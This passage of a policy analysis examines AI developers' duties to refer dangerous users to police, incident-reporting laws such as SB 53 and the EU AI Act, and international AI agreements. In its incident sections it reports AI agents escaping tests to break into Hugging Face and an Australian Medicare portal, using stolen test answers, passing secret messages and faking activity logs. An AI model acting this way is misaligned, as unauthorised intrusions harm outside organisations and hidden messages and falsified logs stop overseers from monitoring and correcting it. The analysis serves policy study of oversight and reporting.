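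On 29 October 2026, Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, invoked the duty to protect third parties. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae, its main reply on this duty was that neither the company, nor Altman, nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, so none of them had a duty to tell the police (see also Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). OpenAI also raised the product-status and free-speech defences it uses against injured users.

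The lack of a licence is a good answer to the California statute but a weaker one to *Tarasoff*, because the court based that duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, before the statute existed. The plaintiffs can point out that people confide in ChatGPT, that OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, and that the company could cut the user off. But a therapist treats a patient in person and can start proceedings to commit him to hospital. OpenAI had never met Van Rootselaar and, as far as it knew, had ended its dealings with her eight months before the attack. The campus police in *Tarasoff* had questioned Poddar face to face and still owed no duty. OpenAI therefore seems to have the better argument on the special relationship under existing law, although a court could extend the exception.

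The plaintiffs have a stronger case on the seriousness of the threat, if they can prove that the reviewers recommended a referral. OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be both credible and imminent, whereas the California statute requires only a serious threat. OpenAI may therefore have been right in June 2025 that no danger was imminent and still have missed a serious threat. The company also argues that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. This is weak evidence that the danger had passed, because a person who has finished planning has fewer questions to ask.

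The plaintiffs' biggest problem, after proving a special relationship, is showing that the victims were identifiable. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district put the full record at more than 29,000 messages, and Infobae does not explain the difference. If OpenAI is right, it could not have warned the people who died, and *Thompson* would count heavily against the plaintiffs.

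When a developer calls the police, officers need to know who the suspect is more than who the victims are. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI held the user's name, email address and approximate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. OpenAI's privacy policy for users in Canada already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not oblige it to do so.

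The plaintiffs would also have to prove that calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack in February 2026. That depends on what the police could lawfully have done with a report of alarming conversations, and on whether their response would still have had an effect eight months later. If the cases move to British Columbia, as OpenAI wants, *Tarasoff* would not bind the court there.

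Much of this depends on conversations that few outsiders have read. OpenAI tried to keep them secret, citing the continuing police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments in her order of 3 December and noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, according to Infobae. She ordered the parties to file the complaints by 8 December and allowed them to black out only one name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete chat logs, which could show what information OpenAI's reviewers had when they decided.

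British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also seeking documents about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked a court there to review the commissioner's order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The Florida State University suits

The 2025 shooting at Florida State University appears to have left much less time for a warning. According to chat logs obtained by Mother Jones, the defendant received tactical advice from ChatGPT just before he opened fire. Unless OpenAI already had reason to worry about him, a report to the police would probably have arrived too late, and a refusal from ChatGPT would have been more useful.

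The arguments in Florida are therefore more about ChatGPT's answers than about anyone's failure to call the police. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field reported. This argument is persuasive for a fact that anyone could find in a library, but less so if ChatGPT adapted its advice to a particular attack. OpenAI has since added that established law does not recognise the amended claims, according to Mathur-Ashton. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation of the company.

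### How many people a detector would flag

A duty to report every threat a company detects could send the police far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of them would flag about 119. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it would produce about 1.2 million false alarms, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. If the company forwarded every flag, the police could not investigate them all, and the 119 real cases would be hard to find.

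Now suppose that staff spend ten minutes on each flagged account, recognise 90% of the real planners and clear 99.9% of the others.

| | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 119 | 1.2 million |
| Referred to the police after human review | 107 | 1,200 |

About one referral in 12 is now correct. A large developer could afford the review, which would take around 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 full-time staff.

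These numbers are invented, and clearing 99.9% of the false alarms is optimistic. If the reviewers cleared 99%, they would refer 12,000 harmless people, and only about one referral in 113 would be correct. Reviewers may also repeat the software's mistakes, because both can mistake a realistic short story for a plan.

The 1.2 million false alarms are a strong argument against a duty to report every flag, but they are a much weaker defence once a company's own staff have read the conversation and concluded that the threat is credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened at OpenAI. The relevant figure is then how often users whom reviewers consider dangerous go on to attack someone.

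Looser criteria like those in O'Leary's letter have a drawback too. Suppose reviewers using them refer 95% of planners instead of 90%, and 0.5% of harmless flagged users instead of 0.1%. The company would refer about six more planners and 4,800 more harmless people.

### What companies tell users about police referrals

Users can learn little about these criteria from the companies. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in October 2026. They studied "proactive referral", in which a company reports a private conversation to the authorities without being asked.

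OpenAI was the most specific, as only it limited referrals to imminent risks of violence against others and said that trained people decide when to make them. This assumes that its April 2026 safety notice overrides its privacy policy, which OpenAI updated in September and which still allows it to share data to protect property. No company explained which of its documents takes precedence. None listed the facts that lead to a referral, required an identifiable target or promised to tell the user afterwards. Google and xAI did not name the police as a possible recipient.

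Three study authors evaluated the documents and were unanimous on 41 of 48 judgements. Their results describe what companies publish, which may differ from what the companies do.

Cheon and colleagues also propose eight criteria, based largely on American rules about when doctors, therapists and email providers may disclose confidential information. A referral would always require a serious risk to life or physical safety, a good-faith judgement based on facts in the conversation, and human review. The company would have to publish its procedure and the deciding factors in advance, and hand over only the necessary information. The danger would normally also have to be imminent and the target identifiable.

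They recommend two further safeguards for companies: sending people at risk of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police, and telling users about a referral once the danger has passed. For the state, they recommend separate approval by a judge before prosecutors use a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. They apply the criteria to several difficult cases:

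| What the user writes | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| An angry wish to kill people, with no sign of a plan | Not refer; suggest counselling if needed |
| A threat to stab a particular person tonight with a knife the user has | Refer, with only the threat and the necessary identifying details |
| That the user has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a place or date | Refer only if a reviewer confirms the intent and a realistic possibility of carrying it out |
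| A plan to hurt relatives and then commit suicide | Refer the threat to the relatives if it meets the criteria; direct the user to crisis support for the suicide risk |

The third case, an exception to the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target, comes closest to Tumbler Ridge. Published accounts do not establish whether Van Rootselaar described real preparations before June 2025, so it is unclear whether the exception covered her.

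### The costs of calling the police

In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had been using Claude as a diary, according to a news report that Cheon and colleagues cite. The arrest does not show whether the referral prevented a shooting or whether she would never have hurt anybody.

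Fear of such arrests might stop people from seeking help, though the evidence is indirect. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance, and that some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear coercive treatment. Nobody appears to have measured how police referrals affect what people tell chatbots. If troubled users stopped confiding in a chatbot, its developer would lose both the warning signs and the chance to direct them to help.

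The law professor Michael Geist raises a broader privacy objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), arguing that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably require companies to analyse private exchanges. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he favours making companies more open about their practices instead. His privacy objection is strong against a new duty to search for threats, but weaker against a duty that begins after a company has chosen to monitor its users and a reviewer has found a credible threat, as OpenAI's allegedly did.

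A duty to warn would give developers an incentive to avoid it by reviewing fewer conversations. Liability could also lead them to report too many people, since that is the safest course for a company if a victim's family can sue over a missed attack but nobody can sue over a mistaken referral. American platforms must already report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, and Cheon and colleagues cite a study in which poor-quality reports overloaded the police.

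The harm done by a mistaken referral depends partly on how the police respond. In the example above, if the police stopped one in ten of the 107 planners, they would prevent about 11 attacks and contact 1,200 harmless people, or roughly 110 for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if each contact were a short conversation at the door, but fewer would if some led to armed confrontations or forced hospital stays. The case for a legal duty is strongest when a trained reviewer has found a serious and credible threat to other people's lives and the company sends only what the police need to assess it. A duty limited to imminent attacks would not cover someone who is buying weapons for an attack next year.

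### Proposed laws

Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, does not clearly require companies to call the police. It would make them report their criteria and procedures for notifying law enforcement, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). If a user expressed an intention to hurt others, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human support. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP about a possible killing or serious injury, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. In that summary, the government does not say that a company would break the law by failing to notify the police.

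The bill is also slow. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* reported in June that passing it could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months. On that timetable, the guidelines would not arrive before the end of 2028. On 19 November, a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses and neither house had passed the bill, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has told reporters that he is open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

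British Columbia asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies accountable. The provincial government then lost an election, and its departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on the incoming premier to continue both that effort and the lawsuit (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

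The European Union already has a firmer rule for some online services. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The act was written with services that store users' content in mind, and it is debatable how far it covers chatbot conversations.

In the United States, federal law allows email and messaging providers to disclose communications in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. Whether this law covers chatbots is unsettled. According to Cheon and colleagues, the legal scholar Anat Lior has proposed that AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff* and decided case by case. American courts could adopt her proposal without a new statute, but a developer would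 not know exactly when the duty applied until it had been sued.

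## Reporting hazards and incidents to governments

Police referrals concern dangerous users, but governments also want to know about dangerous models. Since August 2025, new laws have required developers to report certain incidents to governments. These laws cover less than their names suggest. For example, California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report that about 700 of its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

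### How a reporting duty works

Suppose the bookkeeping model enters the supplier's server on 1 March. Monitoring software logs the intrusion that night, an engineer reads the log on 20 March, and the developer's safety team decides on 2 April that the model had no permission to be there. With a 15-day deadline, the report could be due on 16 March, 4 April or 17 April, depending on which event the deadline runs from. Counting from the team's decision gives a developer more time if it investigates slowly, but counting from the intrusion may penalize a developer for missing a deadline before it knew there was anything to report.

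The deadline applies only if the intrusion is a reportable event. If only harm must be reported, officials learn about the model after it has hurt somebody. Requiring reports of conduct, such as entering a computer without permission, alerts them earlier but also leads to more trivial reports.

The law also has to specify who receives the report and what it must contain. An official who gets only a date and two sentences cannot tell whether the fault affects one model or many. Someone then has to decide who else to tell, because a report that only the government sees doesn't help the supplier or a rival developer.

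### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk, to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. The deadlines in days are set out in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, rather than in the act. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers may rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, and Meta declined.

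Under the code, a developer files a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on this duty does not apply to Article 55.

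The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

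New York's legislators copied these definitions into the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

| | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
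|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California |
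| Clock starts | Code: when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
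| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, same as California |
| Content | Code: dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model and the response, with causes | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same as California |

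Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights that New York gives developers a fifth of the time California does to report an incident. The shorter deadline will achieve little if few events qualify for reporting. When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. If the intrusion in the bookkeeping example were serious enough to qualify, New York's period would probably start on 20 March, when the engineer read the log. In California, SB 53 does not define discovery, so the developer could argue that it did not discover a critical safety incident until its team identified one on 2 April.

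The European reporting requirement is broader than California's because it includes indirect harm to one person. If a chatbot's answers contributed to a suicide in France, the death might have to be reported to the AI Office. The same death in California would not easily fit any of the four categories in SB 53.

Cal OES may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and the legislature an annual report containing anonymised totals. New York's first such report is due a year later. Neither state's reporting law requires anyone to tell the victim or other developers about an incident. The anonymised totals would not help other developers much, because they would not describe how the model failed.

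### Safety frameworks and whistleblowers

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework under SB 53. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to critical incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can be part of the system card.

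The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to report every intrusion by its agents would have to keep that promise, even if the intrusion was not a critical safety incident. But the company writes the framework, so it can leave the promise out. RAISE contains nearly the same duty, except that the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail". Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the framework, and the public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

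Frameworks and reports depend on what the company chooses to reveal, and SB 53 gives officials no systematic way to check them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections are therefore important for enforcing the rest of it.

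SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

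The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It also does not cover employees who contact a journalist or the victim. It uses the high threshold of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported that agents had entered one foreign website might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected crimes and other violations to the authorities. RAISE has no whistleblower section, but it requires large developers to register with the state. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

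### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

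Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether California's definition covered the attack. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception trigger could apply. They found the trigger's first condition arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but no public information at the time showed whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests probably didn't cover the break-in, since OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because a break-in with no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

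Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception condition much easier to meet.

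It is also less clear than Snow suggests whether the last condition was met. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both. They did not cause catastrophic harm, but the deception trigger requires only that the conduct demonstrate an increased risk of such harm. A court could reasonably decide either way, and none appears to have considered the question.

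If a reporting duty had applied, OpenAI would have met it comfortably, assuming it discovered the incident on 20 July. Counting from that date, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August under SB 53. But the discovery date is uncertain. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May but limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI called what OpenAI knew, and when, "an open question".

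A mandatory report might not have answered that question, because California requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, how long detection and containment took, whether there had been earlier signs, and when OpenAI alerted the victim.

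### The Medicare portal and the other incidents

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare portal, part of a service that reports statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 September, and the EU code's five-day deadline by 5 September. OpenAI would have missed both. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the intrusion on 26 August or later. But New York's RAISE Act was not in force, the damage appears to have been limited, and nothing made public points to the deception that California's SB 53 requires for an incident to be reportable. A duty to report would not have helped Australia directly, because the reports go to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels.

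Most of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten such a delay unless the law also requires developers to look for incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to add a similar requirement to SB 53, under which developers would have to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

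Other developers disclosed intrusions. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mission Local reports that Meta's systems also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The Indian Express lists Google among the companies that have reported unintended behaviour but gives no dates, so the deadlines cannot be applied to Google's case.

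| Incident | Date of event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, possibly with earlier signs | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | California: no, according to Cal OES. EU: arguably, by 25 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | To the government, 10 September | California: probably not. EU: doubtful, as the victim was Australian; otherwise by 5 September at the latest |
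| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | California: no, according to Mission Local. EU: arguably, five days after discovery |
| German website | May | Not established | Reuters, early September | California: no, according to Mission Local. EU: probably, five days after OpenAI became aware |
| Meta's systems | Not established | By 9 September | By 9 September | California: no, according to Mission Local. EU: arguably, "without undue delay", if Meta had still not signed the code |

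The European answers are uncertain for two reasons. First, a break-in that harms nobody may not be a serious incident under the act, although the code's category of cybersecurity breaches seems to include it. Second, Article 55 applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it may not cover some of these agents, which ran on models that nobody outside the company could use. The German case is the strongest because the victim was in the EU. The duty already existed in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

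### What the laws miss

SB 53 can apply to incidents during training or testing. It exempts only deception in a test designed to elicit it, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But a model under test rarely injures anyone, so testing incidents can usually qualify only through the complicated deception trigger. The company must investigate to know whether an agent deceived its developer or revealed a catastrophic risk, and officials hear nothing until the company concludes that it did. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require companies to have this information before they report, because reports are supposed to produce it.

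Near misses usually go unreported too. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the last step, the agents would have been just as dangerous, but there would have been no breach to announce. American pilots can report close calls confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. None of the AI laws creates a similar system.

A developer may also discover a hazard without any incident. Neither the 20 break-ins in the bookkeeping test nor Astra's attempts to put harmful code into outside software in AISI's simulation would be reportable in California. A large developer could include such findings in the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that it sends to Cal OES, but a company that does less assessment will have fewer findings to include. SB 53 also restricts who may see these summaries and does not list them among the documents that Cal OES may pass on,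 whereas New York's office may share them with other governmental bodies. California's restriction is hard to justify, since the summaries may contain the earliest evidence of a danger to national security.

Victims abroad are in the worst position. Cal OES may inform the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inform a foreign one. New York may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia if officials there in New York read the phrase broadly. The EU can exchange confidential information with countries that have signed an agreement to protect it, as Arnold and Llerena note. None of the laws requires the developer to email the owner of the system, which would be faster than any of these routes.

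### Wider triggers and their costs

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that change what officials know about the risk. These would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if no harm resulted. For most events, they favour either a brief notice followed by a detailed report once the company has contained the problem, or regular reports that combine many minor events. They also want regulators to be able to investigate and to revise the reporting triggers.

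A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That objection is reasonable. At the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation, a company whose agents performed a million tasks a day would have more than 600 flags to report daily, and officials would learn little from most of them. A narrower reporting rule, such as one limited to confirmed cases of an agent entering an outsider's system without permission, would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare cases with far fewer reports.

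Like a duty to call the police, wider reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for hazards. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments. Anonymous, combined reports would also help, although they would make it harder for officials to ask a particular company about a fault it reported.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if no injury resulted. Wiener is probably right, but the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same argument about severity. The bill also required annual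 outside audits, which would have been a more certain improvement.

### Carnegie's study of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) of how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose evidence that lets the government check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a critical first step that is already influencing other states, and they expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and more serious.

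Singer, Ziosi and colleagues find that important parts of the bargain are unfinished. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Events in 2026 strongly support that last point. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

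The writers have inside knowledge of the law, which is useful but also a reason for some caution about their favourable view of its design. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at Cal OES.

The study also predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The Medicare intrusion appears to have caused little harm, so Australia would have needed a rule that applied to a Californian company and made the unauthorised entry itself reportable.

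## Proposals for international AI safety standards

Australia had no rule requiring anyone to tell it when OpenAI agents entered its Medicare portal, and an international agreement could have provided one. Governments and companies have made several agreements about advanced AI since 2023, but most are voluntary and none clearly required anyone to tell Australia. Sponsors of the more ambitious 2026 proposals want common tests, a register of incidents and perhaps a new agency. However, the United States opposes global regulation, and neither it nor China signed the main appeal.

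### Voluntary commitments

In October 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies published the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should test models internally and through independent outsiders before release, publish reports on what the models can and cannot do, and work towards sharing information about incidents. In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire, so readers can compare their answers, but the OECD publishes them without auditing them.

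Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep those risks below a set limit. Few later proposals restrict development so directly, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it. A company that counted only mass-casualty risks as intolerable could release the bookkeeping model without breaking its promise.

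California's SB 53 has since turned part of the Seoul pledge into law, but a company's promise to stop development is enforceable under the law only if the company's own framework includes it. The rest of the pledge is still voluntary, as are the other results of the summits that Britain, South Korea and France had hosted by September 2025, when WSOC-TV published its news report *AI's double-edged sword*.

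On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, hire an outside assessor, and have both the team and the assessor report to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* concludes that the accord adds little to what leading companies had already promised.

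### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds states, not companies, and requires each party to ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a party may either apply the treaty's duties directly or take other suitable measures.

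Parties must also have procedures for identifying and reducing risks. They must require testing before first use "where appropriate" and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. They should exchange information about significant effects of AI. But the treaty does not define a frontier model, prescribe a test or set a deadline for reporting an incident. It does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether the treaty covers an agent that escapes from a developer's internal test.

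The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The United States signed in 2024, but a signature alone does not bind a country to a treaty's terms.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI but is not allowed to tell governments what policies to adopt. Every country can discuss policies at the dialogue, but its conclusions are not binding.

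The panel warned in June 2026 of possible catastrophic harm, and the first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued there that a patchwork of national rules raises costs, fragments markets and protects nobody. In September, he welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts at AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

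Both bodies were among seven measures that a UN advisory group proposed in 2024. The others were an exchange for comparing technical standards, a network for training officials, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that these measures are basic tools for building trust and would not create a world regulator. A commentary from Singapore Law Watch acknowledges that UN processes are slow but supports the dialogue because every country has a seat.

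### Agreed prohibitions

Another approach is to agree on what nobody may do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. A few weeks before that deadline, no such agreement appears to exist. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* doubted from the start that the United States or China would adopt red lines.

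The campaign gives examples of what could be prohibited but does not endorse any specific prohibition. According to CoinGeek, the examples include authority for AI systems to launch nuclear weapons, their use for mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Even a prohibition that looks simple can be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping a test, so OpenAI could argue that it never "released" them and that an AI platform is not critical infrastructure. Governments would have to settle both points in the text. The nuclear example is clearer, but a state could prove compliance only by letting outsiders examine some of its most secret systems.

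Since 3 October 2026, Team Human, a campaign led by more than 60 online creators, has been demanding an international agreement to slow AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### A new international agency

The main proposal from governments is President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders signed it at first, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

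1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
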